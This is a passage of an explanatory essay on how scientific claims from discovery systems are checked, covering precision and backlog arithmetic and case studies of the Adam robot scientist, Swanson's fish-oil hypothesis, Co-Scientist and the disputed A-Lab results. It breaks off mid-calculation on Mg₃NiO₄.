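# How people have checked scientific claims made by machines, and which checks can handle far larger numbers

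## Machine-made claims and the cost of checking them

A discovery system is a computer system that proposes scientific claims. The claim may be that an unknown compound has a certain structure, a certain gene codes for an enzyme, a theorem holds, or a drug slows a disease. Some discovery systems also test their claims, while others rely on people to test them. Validation means deciding whether to believe such a claim, and it always requires resources such as hours of reading, laboratory supplies or computer time. A chemist using one of the early systems could check its short list of candidate structures by hand. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a single model, which would take one mathematician years to referee.

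Machines that make scientific claims go back to DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the mid-1960s to work out molecular structures from mass spectra (records of the masses of a molecule and its fragments). The Automated Mathematician, BACON, Eurisko and Glauber followed in the 1970s and 1980s, and Adam, a robot that ran its own yeast experiments, followed in the 2000s. Eureqa (2009) and AI Feynman (2020) searched for formulas that fit data, and AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicted the shapes of proteins. The newest systems are mostly agents, which are large language models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Google DeepMind has Co-Scientist for hypotheses, AlphaEvolve for algorithms and Aletheia for proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*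 reports that some critics object to AI companies presenting such systems as discoverers, because they think new knowledge comes from shared work and a growing stock of tools. Their objection is about credit, and a claim needs the same checking whoever gets the credit for it.

Validating a claim means checking whether it is correct, whether people interpret it correctly, and whether it is new. A correct claim can be easy to misread, as shown by a case in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay for which the company interviewed ten of its own researchers and engineers. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring process behind many deaths from cirrhosis. He picked two candidates, and the AI system Co-Scientist picked three. In assays with live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of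 Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. The claim that those two drugs block fibrosis in liver cells is therefore correct, but a reader can easily take it to mean that they would help a patient, which no assay on cells can establish.

Mathematics has the same gap. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the theorem people cared about.

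Novelty is a separate matter. José Penadés and a team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem in 2024, its top-ranked hypothesis was the team's unpublished answer. Google told Penadés that the system had not had access to the result. The episode is evidence about what the system can do, but the laboratory learned nothing new from the hypothesis.

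### How many accepted claims are true

Most of the arithmetic of checking concerns correctness alone. Suppose a discovery system produces some number of claims. The base rate, *b*, is the share of them that are true before anyone checks. A check has a sensitivity, *s*, the share of true claims that it accepts, and a false-positive rate, *f*, the share of false claims that it accepts. Out of every *N* claims the check therefore accepts *bsN* true ones and (1 − *b*)*fN* false ones. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true:

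$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are true, and a check catches 90% of the true ones. It accepts 90 of the 100 true claims. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also accepts 495 of the 9,900 false claims, so its precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, is 15%. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% instead, the check accepts about 10 false claims and its precision rises to 90%. The table adds other base rates, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

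| Base rate | False-positive rate | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A check with a 5% error rate can pass a set of claims that is two-thirds true or almost entirely false, depending on what share of the claims tested were true. Estimating precision therefore requires knowing that share as well as how accurate the check is.

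Better sensitivity does little to help when true claims are rare. Raise it from 90% to a perfect 100% in the 1% case, leave the false-positive rate at 5%, and precision creeps from 15% to 17%. To get a pile that is even half true, the false-positive rate has to fall below about 0.9%. (Statisticians call the expected share of false claims among the accepted ones the false discovery rate.)

Two mediocre checks in a row can work as well as one good check if their errors are independent. Two runs of the 5% check would then accept 81 true claims and about 25 false ones, raising precision to 77%. But if the second run errs on exactly the same claims as the first, it removes none of the 495 false claims that the first run accepted.

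The base rate, *b*, is usually the number people know least about, and the people who build a discovery system can change it without meaning to. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Co-Scientist, wants models that can detect the limits of their knowledge. But Google DeepMind says that agents tuned for caution drift towards what is already known, while agents tuned for originality go wrong more often. Asking for bolder claims therefore probably lowers *b*, and a check that was good enough for a cautious version of a system may be too weak for a bolder one.

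### When claims arrive faster than anyone can check them

Precision describes the results of checking, and capacity is the number of claims that people and equipment can check in a month. If λ claims arrive each month and the laboratory can check μ, with λ larger than μ, the backlog after *t* months is (λ − μ)*t*, which grows without limit as long as the two rates stay the same.

Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on AI in research, gives a simple example. A research group used to come up with 10 good candidates a month and could test 8. Its backlog grew by 24 a year, which it could manage by dropping its weakest ideas. With AI, the group comes up with 100 candidates a month but its testing capacity rises only to 10, so the backlog grows by 90 a month. After a year the backlog reaches 1,080, and a candidate added to the end of the queue will wait nine years to be tested.

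The queue of claims can grow long even before λ exceeds μ. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and checking times both vary at random, the average number of claims waiting or being checked is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ = λ/μ. That average rises from 4 claims at 80% of capacity to 99 claims at 99%.

When a laboratory has more candidates than it can test, people eventually discard some. Discarding is itself a check, but nobody has measured its sensitivity, so it is better to screen deliberately. Suppose that 1% of the group's 100 monthly candidates are true and that its laboratory test makes no errors. If the group tests ten candidates a month at random, it will find an average of one true claim every ten months. If it first applies a quick screen with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, about six candidates a month will pass. The laboratory can test all six, and it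 will find an average of nine true claims in ten months. The screen also eliminates the backlog, though it rejects one true claim in ten.

The queue returns once the discovery system speeds up again. At 1,000 candidates a month, the same screen passes 58 or 59, far more than the laboratory can test. A screen with a 0.1% false-positive rate passes about ten, right at the laboratory's limit. Past roughly 1,100 candidates a month, the true claims alone would exceed what the laboratory can test, even if the screen stopped every false one. A better filter postpones the backlog for a long time, but if claims keep multiplying, someone eventually has to raise μ or accept some claims without a laboratory test.

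How hard it is to raise μ depends on the field. According to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), verifying a candidate in mathematics or in the search for better programs costs close to nothing, and the answer often comes as soon as the candidate exists. In biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The limited information matters as much as the slowness, because it means that the laboratory test has a false-positive rate of its own, so the perfect bench in the example above is a generous assumption.

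Money can buy some laboratory capacity. Sina reports that in July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory that should make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or over 6,000 a month. But automation does not make cells grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the experiments people can automate are still "mostly some chemistry experiments". Animal experiments are much harder to automate.

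Mathematicians have verifiers that take little effort to run and accept or reject a claim without human judgement. They still face the problem, because a computer can confirm ten thousand proofs overnight without any person having understood one. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### Evidence of a backlog

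The largest attempt so far to measure any of this is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combined three sources of data. The first was a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model. The team filtered these down to scientific work by removing private and educational use, keeping the occupations where research is concentrated, and then applying a classifier for science. The second was an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models. The third, which provides the evidence on checking, was a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain.

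Of those scientists, 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. When asked what held their research back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. The figure was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

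The respondents also reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves the average amount, a quarter is about an hour and three-quarters a week. Codreanu calls this the "verification tax", and told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that its size was among the findings that surprised him most.

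These figures deserve some caution. The team recruited its respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The 41% who reported a growing backlog are a minority, and they gave impressions rather than counts. The study also didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that most are plausible enough to be worth a look, but that is a guess, and the value of testing them depends on how many are true. If 300 of a thousand waiting hypotheses are true, the backlog is a serious waste, but if only three are true, a decent screen would clear most of it. Google's interests also matter a little, since it sells AI to scientists and invests in automated laboratories, and so benefits from reports of both time savings and a bottleneck.

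Logs of actual use don't rely on scientists' memory, but they are an imperfect measure of checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. The academics followed up on the output after about one request in three, and more often when the request took greater expertise. Some follow-ups could be requests to clarify or revise rather than to check, so the figure overstates checking inside the conversation. It also leaves out checks made elsewhere, such as at the bench or in the library. Together, the two studies support only a modest conclusion, that checking already takes a noticeable part of scientists' time and a large minority feel that they are falling behind.

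The cost of checking seems to affect which claims people pursue. Sina reports that nearly half of the respondents to the Google and MIT survey said AI pushed them towards safer, more incremental projects with plentiful data and clear standards for success. Fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to explore risky, unknown areas.

### Checking each claim, or checking the method

Per-claim checks require human work on every claim, such as a referee reading the paper or a technician repeating the experiment. A per-method check measures a discovery system's reliability once, for instance by running it on problems with known answers that neither the system nor its makers could have seen. People can then use many of the system's later claims without inspecting each one.

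If an expert needs ten hours to check a claim, checking 10,000 claims takes 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work. Checking 500 test cases at the same rate takes 5,000 hours, whether the system goes on to make 10,000 claims or 10 million.

How many claims a check can handle depends on the human work it requires, not how often it runs. A proof assistant examines every proof separately, but the computer does that work. A person still has to read each formal statement to see whether it matches the intended theorem. This takes less work than refereeing the proof, but the total still grows with the number of theorems.

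A per-method check measures how often a system's claims are true, but it can't identify the false ones. If 90% of the accepted claims are true, about ten in every hundred are false, and any of the hundred could be among them. Confidence scores can narrow this down. AlphaFold gives one for each part of each predicted structure, and researchers value it partly because they can use the scores to decide when to turn to another method. Google DeepMind considers doing the same for open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem. The measured rate also applies only to the system and kind of question tested. It can go out of date without any visible sign when the model is updated or when researchers move from well-studied proteins to unusual ones.

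The kind of check a claim needs depends on how people will use it. A precision of 90% is ample for choosing the next hundred compounds to synthesise, since the synthesis will expose the failures. A one-in-ten chance of error is far too high for a claim about a drug that doctors are about to give to patients, so somebody has to check that claim individually.

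## Repeating the experiment by other means

Adam, the robot that ran its own yeast experiments, is a well-documented case because its builders later checked its claims by hand. They had it study "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Biochemists knew these enzymes must exist, because the reactions they drive take place in yeast cells, but didn't know which genes code for them. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam proposed 20 pairings of a gene with an enzyme, covering 13 orphan enzymes, and then tested all 20 itself.

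### How Adam made and tested a claim

Adam worked from a computer model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells turn into one another. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam first listed the reactions with no known gene and worked out which ones a cell needs to grow normally. For each of these, it collected the genes that code for the reaction's class of enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. The closest matches became its hypotheses. Genes with similar sequences usually share an ancestor and often still do the same job, but there are many exceptions, so every match needed a test.

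Three of the 20 hypotheses concerned one enzyme, 2A2OA, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biochemists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes code for it. Adam's database held one gene for the enzyme, from a rat. The closest matches in yeast were YER152C, BNA3 and ARO8, in that order, and Adam proposed all three.

To test a pairing, Adam used a yeast strain that lacks the suspected gene. If the gene does code for the enzyme, then adding a metabolite from near the missing reaction should change that strain's growth in a way that it doesn't change the growth of normal yeast. Writing *G* for growth, and + or − for medium with or without the added metabolite, the effect to look for is

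$$\Delta=(G_{\text{deletion},+}-G_{\text{deletion},-})-(G_{\text{normal},+}-G_{\text{normal},-})$$

The second bracket removes the metabolite's effect on any yeast. Each plate had 96 wells, so Adam could grow 24 copies of each of the four combinations, in a layout that kept a warm edge or corner from favouring one of them. It measured the cloudiness of every well over several days and fitted a growth curve to each. It then trained classifiers to tell the deletion strain's response from the normal strain's, which is a more flexible version of the subtraction above. Finally, it shuffled the labels at random to estimate the P value, which is how often a classifier would do as well by luck.

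Eighteen of the 20 pairings passed at P below 0.05. Twelve of the 18 had no earlier evidence behind them, and these were the discoveries that King and colleagues reported. (Twenty tests at that threshold call for a correction for multiple testing, which would weaken the borderline cases.)

### The checks by hand

Growth is an indirect sign of what an enzyme does, but King and colleagues also measured 2A2OA activity directly. They purified the proteins that the three genes code for and mixed each with the enzyme's raw materials. According to the team's laboratory protocol, *Protein expression*, a working 2A2OA enzyme produces glutamate. A second enzyme in the mixture breaks the glutamate down and releases a compound that absorbs ultraviolet light, so rising absorbance indicates that the protein has 2A2OA activity. As controls, the team ran the same assay on a protein that Adam had not linked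 to 2A2OA and on a mixture with no added protein. All three of Adam's candidates were active.

The team also built strains that lacked two of the three genes. A yeast gene often has a spare relative (14 of Adam's 20 do), so deleting it may do little if the relative takes over. Deleting ARO8 and BNA3 together killed the cells. Deleting ARO8 and YER152C together changed growth more than deleting either one alone. Cells without BNA3 and YER152C behaved much like cells without BNA3 alone. The team described all three results as consistent with Adam's claims, but the last would also be expected if YER152C had nothing to do with the enzyme.

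The third check was to read the literature on all 20 genes. Six of the pairings already had good published evidence. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The literature also pointed to one probable error, the claim that a gene called BCY1 codes for a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine.

| Evidence outside Adam's own growth tests | Hypotheses | Passed Adam's growth test |
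|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence | 13 | 12 |
| Already well supported | 6 | 5 |
| Probably false (BCY1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The six rediscoveries add no new knowledge, but they give a rough measure of the growth test's accuracy. The test accepted five of the six, a sensitivity of 83%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The only case for estimating the false-positive rate is BCY1, which the test accepted. The test also passed 18 of 20 claims, so it can't have removed many false ones. If most of Adam's claims are true, that is mainly due to the sequence search that proposed them.

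Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, count three conclusions that the team verified by experiment and "a further 6" that the literature supported. ARO8 belongs to both groups, so the total is eight genes, not nine. The overlap also means that the team tested only two of the 12 new claims, those for BNA3 and YER152C, by direct assay. The other ten rested on the growth test and the sequence match.

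### Why a different measurement is stronger evidence

Adam's result for BCY1 was statistically clear. Adam tested 11 metabolites that should affect a strain without glutaminase, and all 11 affected the BCY1 strain, with P below 0.0001. The classifier separated the two strains' responses with 92% accuracy, the second-best figure among the 20. By contrast, the MEU1 pairing, which the literature supports, failed with P = 0.14.

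The difference in growth was real, but Adam probably had the wrong reason for it. BCY1 codes for part of a protein kinase, a kind of molecular switch that controls other enzymes, and removing that part could disturb growth enough to explain everything Adam measured. Adam's model of the cell contained reactions but no control mechanisms, so it had no way to consider this explanation. (The team left open the possibility that BCY1 does both jobs.)

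Another laboratory could have grown the same strains in the same media and obtained the same curves, and more repeats would have lowered the P value further. But the original experiment and its repetition would share a correlated error, a mistake that the producer of a claim and its checker are both likely to make. A direct assay for glutaminase would avoid this error because it tests whether the purified protein breaks down glutamine, regardless of what else its gene controls in the cell.

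Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that half of 100 hypotheses are true, and that a growth test accepts 45 true ones and 10 false ones. Its precision is 82%. Suppose also that eight of the ten false claims passed because deleting the gene disturbs growth by some other route, and two passed by luck. Running the growth test again removes the two lucky ones, and precision rises only to 85%. Now suppose that the second test is a direct assay that accepts 5% of false claims, regardless of why they passed the first time. On average it leaves half a false claim, and precision is 99%. (Both figures assume that the second test loses no true claims.)

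Plain repetition is still the right check for bad luck, contamination or a mislabelled strain. Adam repeated a semi-automated predecessor's experiments on how yeast makes certain amino acids and got slightly better results, which is decent evidence that the new machine worked.

A direct assay can mislead too, because a protein may carry out a reaction in a test tube that it hardly ever performs in a living cell. The assay on YER152C shows what its protein can do, but the growth experiments, despite their other faults, are better evidence of whether yeast relies on that protein to make lysine.

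### A record that a computer can search

Repeating an experiment takes less time when the original record is complete, and Adam's was unusually complete. King and colleagues organised it into more than 10,000 "research units", nested ten levels deep, in a formal language that software can query. The record links 6.6 million measurements of cloudiness, which form 26,495 growth curves, to the reasons for taking them, so a person who has a doubt about one well can find out which hypothesis it was used to test. One path runs from the search for orphan enzymes through 2A2OA, the gene YER152C and the trial of lysine to a single well with 298 growth readings.

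The team also used the record to answer a question that Adam had not generated. They compared growth rates across strains and found that a few deletions slowed yeast a lot, while most deletion strains grew slightly faster than normal yeast. This is evidence against the common assumption that normal yeast has evolved to grow as fast as it can.

Such a record preserves failures, which scientists rarely publish. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues on making new vanadium selenite compounds. A machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions to try than experienced chemists did.

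No one could have found the BCY1 error by reading Adam's record, however carefully. The record contained every measurement, but the rival explanation depended on biology missing from the model. A person found the error by reading papers about the gene.

### What happened to Adam's claims

The team's own *Summary of Evidence About the Genes Encoding the Orphan Enzyme 2A2OA* rates the case for YER152C as the weakest of the three, yet that is the claim biological databases have adopted. SGD-Wiki's *YER152C*, a page attached to the main yeast genome database, says the gene's protein has the activity Adam proposed, citing a 1998 paper on related genes and the work of King and colleagues. NCBI's *2-aminoadipate transaminase*, a US government gene record updated in 2024, gives the same function and names the yeast database as its primary source. These entries don't independently confirm the claim,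 because they trace back largely to Adam and the team that checked it.

SGD's *BNA3 / YJL060W Overview*, by contrast, describes BNA3's protein as a kynurenine aminotransferase, which catalyzes a different reaction, and doesn't mention the one Adam proposed. That description is also in doubt. Ohashi, Chaleckis and colleagues (2017), in *Kynurenine aminotransferase activity of Aro8/Aro9 engage tryptophan degradation by producing kynurenic acid*, deleted the candidate genes one at a time and measured the kynurenic acid in the cells, which is what a kynurenine aminotransferase produces. Deleting BNA3 did not reduce it, and the main genes responsible were ARO8 and ARO9.

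The same experiments complicate the work on double deletions. Ohashi and colleagues grew a strain that lacked ARO8, ARO9, BNA3 and YER152C, which include all three of Adam's genes and the pair whose loss Adam's team had found lethal. The cells may have lived because the growth medium contained lysine. If so, the result fits Adam's claim fairly well, since cells that can't make lysine should survive when the medium supplies it. But a difference between the strains could also explain their survival, and Ohashi and colleagues were studying a different reaction.

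The closest thing to an outside test was done in another species. Rząd, Milewski and Gabriel (2018), in *Versatility of putative aromatic aminotransferases from Candida albicans*, looked for the enzyme that helps make lysine in a yeast that infects people, and tested the counterparts of Adam's three genes as candidates. They found that ARO8 has a role in making lysine. The YER152C protein could process certain other amino acids in a test tube but seemed to matter little in living cells, and they saw no role for BNA3 in making or breaking down any of the standard amino acids. A strain lacking ARO8 and both copies of BNA3 grew normally on a medium with no amino acids, so it must have been making its own lysine.

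*Candida* is not baker's yeast, and a gene's function can differ between species, so none of this refutes Adam. But it does raise doubts about the two new 2A2OA claims. In tests by Adam's own team, the proteins perform the reaction in a test tube, but it is unclear how much they contribute in a cell. The ARO8 claim has held up best, and biologists already had evidence for it before Adam ran its first experiment. In 2018 Rząd and colleagues still described the activity that King and colleagues had reported for the three proteins as "putative".

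### Fish oil and Raynaud's

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might treat Raynaud's, a condition in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. Swanson arrived at it by searching published articles, without doing any experiments. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later tool for this kind of search, describes the steps. Swanson first found a few reports that Raynaud's patients have unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then searched the literature on those blood properties, leaving out any title that mentioned Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The argument combined 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's, and nobody had published the idea before.

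Swanson did this largely by hand. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a manual analysis of article titles, and *A Graph-Based Recovery and Decomposition of Swanson's Hypothesis using Semantic Predications* (2013) calls the techniques "manually intensive". Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, credits a program called Arrowsmith, but this is probably a mistake, since an OECD essay by Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues traces Arrowsmith to a 1997 paper. Swanson therefore reached the hypothesis himself, using a procedure that people later automated.

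Automation has trouble choosing what to test. If one paper links A to B and another links B to C, software can propose a link from A to C, and the literature contains an enormous number of such chains. Finding possible links is therefore easy, as Wren argues, but judging which deserve a closer look is hard. A laboratory that tested 1,000 of them at ten a month would need more than eight years.

The test came in 1989, when *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* reported a double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking what. The doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (P = 0.04).

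The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. Among the primary patients, the doctors could no longer trigger an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, against one of nine on olive oil. The trial reports P = 0.05 for that comparison, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for counts this small, gives about 0.16. Finger blood pressure provided stronger evidence. In the coldest water bath, it was 32 mm Hg higher in the primary patients on fish oil than in those on olive oil (P = 0.02).

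Wren calls the trial "proof" of Swanson's hypothesis, which is too strong for 32 patients and a split result. But the trial did test the hypothesis by a different method. Swanson reasoned through a series of steps, and his conclusion could be wrong even if each step were right, for instance if fish oil thins the blood too little to matter. The trial measured directly how patients' fingers respond to cold. Because it didn't test the intermediate steps, it supports the claim that fish oil helps but doesn't settle whether thinner blood is the reason.

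Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that a few leading groups have published roughly 25 specific hypotheses using such methods, and report that experiments have confirmed "some" of them. They don't say how many were tested or how many failed, so a success rate can't be calculated. They also expect that the more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true.

### Newer systems, tested by people

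Most recent systems leave the laboratory work to people, as Swanson did. The liver-fibrosis study tested the drugs' effect directly in cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked, and neither of Gary Peltz's two did. This is weak evidence that the machine chose better than the expert, because randomly splitting five drugs, two of which work, into groups of three and two would put both working drugs in the group of three 30% of the time. Peltz is at Stanford, not Google, which makes the test more independent, but Peltz also set the problem. A repetition by a laboratory with no part in the original work would be a stronger check.

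José Penadés's superbug experiments were done before the machine produced its hypothesis, so enthusiasm for the machine could not have influenced the results. This makes the check less open to bias than most, but it covers only one top-ranked hypothesis, on a problem the researchers had already solved.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Bisht and colleagues group Robin with other systems for which human researchers specified the problem, provided the data and set the criteria for success. A clinical trial still has to show whether the drug helps patients see.

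A success rate also depends on which hypotheses people choose to test. Suppose a system lists 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and an expert with good judgement picks ten to test, of which five succeed. The success rate is 50%, but the system's own precision was 10%, and the expert's selection accounts for the difference. Someone who later tests the system's hypotheses without that expert should expect a lower rate. Similarly, two successes in three tests are weaker evidence for the system if it proposed 300 candidates and people passed over the rest than if it proposed only those three. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central repository in which researchers would register every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. That would at least let people count the proposals, tests and failures.

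### Hours of work and weeks of waiting

The human work of checking *N* claims in a laboratory is roughly

$$H=F+cN$$

where *F* is the work of setting up and *c* is the work that each further claim adds. Adam had a large *F*, since people had to build the robot, the metabolic model and the software. Its *c* was small. It could start about 1,000 experiments a day, and people only had to supply yeast strains and consumables and take away the waste, though King and colleagues advised keeping a technician nearby in case something broke.

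The checks by hand had a much larger *c*. Suppose a technician needs three eight-hour days to purify and assay one protein, and a fourth to read the literature on its gene. Checking all 20 of Adam's claims this way would take 640 hours, or about four months. Checking 10,000 would take 160 years of full-time work. King and colleagues reasonably stopped after assaying the proteins of three genes, but they chose three candidates for the same enzyme, so we can infer little from their result about the other 17 claims. We might have learned a little more from a random sample of three.

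A robot that ran the direct assays could greatly reduce *c*. If it left one hour of human work per claim, 10,000 claims would take five years of one person's time, which a small team could manage. But the work would still grow with the number of claims, and a million would take 500 years. Somebody would also have to design a suitable assay for each kind of claim, because the 2A2OA assay is useless for a glutaminase. Part of what looks like *F* therefore recurs whenever a discovery system moves to a new type of question.

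Robots do less to shorten the wait for results. A typical Adam experiment ran for four days because yeast needs time to grow. A second robot would double the number of plates, but none would finish sooner. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten rounds take 40 days however many robots there are. Bisht and colleagues note that in materials science, an attempt to make a new compound can take months, and someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, used software for that interpretation.

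Clinical trials take even longer. The fish-oil trial followed each patient for 17 weeks, about thirty times as long as one of Adam's experiments. It had 32 patients, barely enough to detect the effect, and testing 10,000 hypotheses in trials of that size would require 320,000. A robot could measure blood flow and process samples, but each patient would still have to take the capsules for weeks before anyone knew whether they worked.

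## Laboratories that interpret their own measurements

Adam's builders read the enzyme assays themselves. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, measures them, and uses software instead of people to decide whether the intended compound has formed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Within months, other chemists had gone through A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

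### From a computed crystal to a powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures with energies computed from quantum mechanics. A compound is stable here if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. The team looked for compounds that were stable or very nearly stable and had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of structures determined by experiment. It dropped compounds that contain radioactive, toxic or very rare elements or that would react with air. From the remaining 146, the team chose targets whose ingredients were easy to get.

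For each target, software trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five ways of making it. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A recipe succeeded if the target made up more than half of the product. After a failure, another program chose a new recipe using the reactions already observed in A-Lab. A-Lab ran 353 experiments this way, about 21 a day.

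### Reading a diffraction pattern

A crystal contains stacks of repeating layers of atoms. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles θ, which follow Bragg's law:

$$n\lambda=2d\sin\theta$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between layers and *n* is a whole number. A powder contains tiny crystals lying in every direction, so a single scan shows a series of peaks. Chemists plot these against 2θ, the angle between the incoming and outgoing beams. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend mostly on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A mixture gives the sum of the patterns of its compounds, which chemists call phases.

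A-Lab's software first used a neural network to compare the measured pattern with simulated patterns of candidate phases and pick out the ones present. It then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method starts from a model of each phase, calculates the pattern that the mixture should give, and adjusts quantities such as the size of the repeating unit and the amount of each phase until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

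$$R_{wp}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}}-y_i^{\text{calculated}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}})^2}}$$

where *y* is the intensity at each angle and the weights *w* give precise readings more influence. A perfect fit scores zero.

A person normally steers a refinement, choosing which quantities to adjust and in what order. In A-Lab a program did this, after training that rewarded it for lowering the score in few steps. In the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they trained the program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. They then used it on targets that together contained 33 different elements. Success on three simple mixtures would be weak evidence that the program could interpret whatever the furnaces produced.

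### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the paper on social media soon after it appeared, then worked on a full analysis with Leslie Schoop of Princeton, according to Chemistry World (2024). *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents that analysis. It covers all 43 compounds that A-Lab's team had listed as made, including two that people had helped make by hand. The group traced the measured curves from the published graphs and refined some of them again. A-Lab's team had classed seven of the 43 as only partial successes, because the target made up less than half of the product. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of fault.

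| Fault | Compounds affected, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence of the predicted order, where a disordered version is known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Many compounds had more than one fault. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none, and mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after A-Lab's team had submitted its paper.

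A-Lab's model for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, fit poorly and left several obvious peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all of them with two leftover ingredients and two known compounds, so the reaction had probably stopped partway.

The most common fault involves disorder. Potassium can replace some of the sodium in table salt, and the two metals occupy the same kind of site at random. Crystallographers describe each of these sites as part sodium and part potassium. The usual energy calculations require a whole atom on every site, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, in which each element has its own sites. A computed structure can therefore look new when it is only an ordered version of a compound that chemists already know in disordered form. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with two thirds of A-Lab's successes.

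### Mg₃NiO₄, a missing peak

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how diffraction can tell order from disorder. (It was one of the two compounds that formed only after people intervened, in this case by grinding and reheating the sample.) Leaving the oxygen aside, the predicted crystal has layers that are half nickel and half magnesium, alternating with layers of pure magnesium. The pattern of layers repeats every 4.20 ångströms. With the usual copper X-ray source, whose wavelength is 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives

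$$\sin\theta=\frac{1.54}{2\times4.20}=0.183,\qquad 2\theta=21.1^\circ$$

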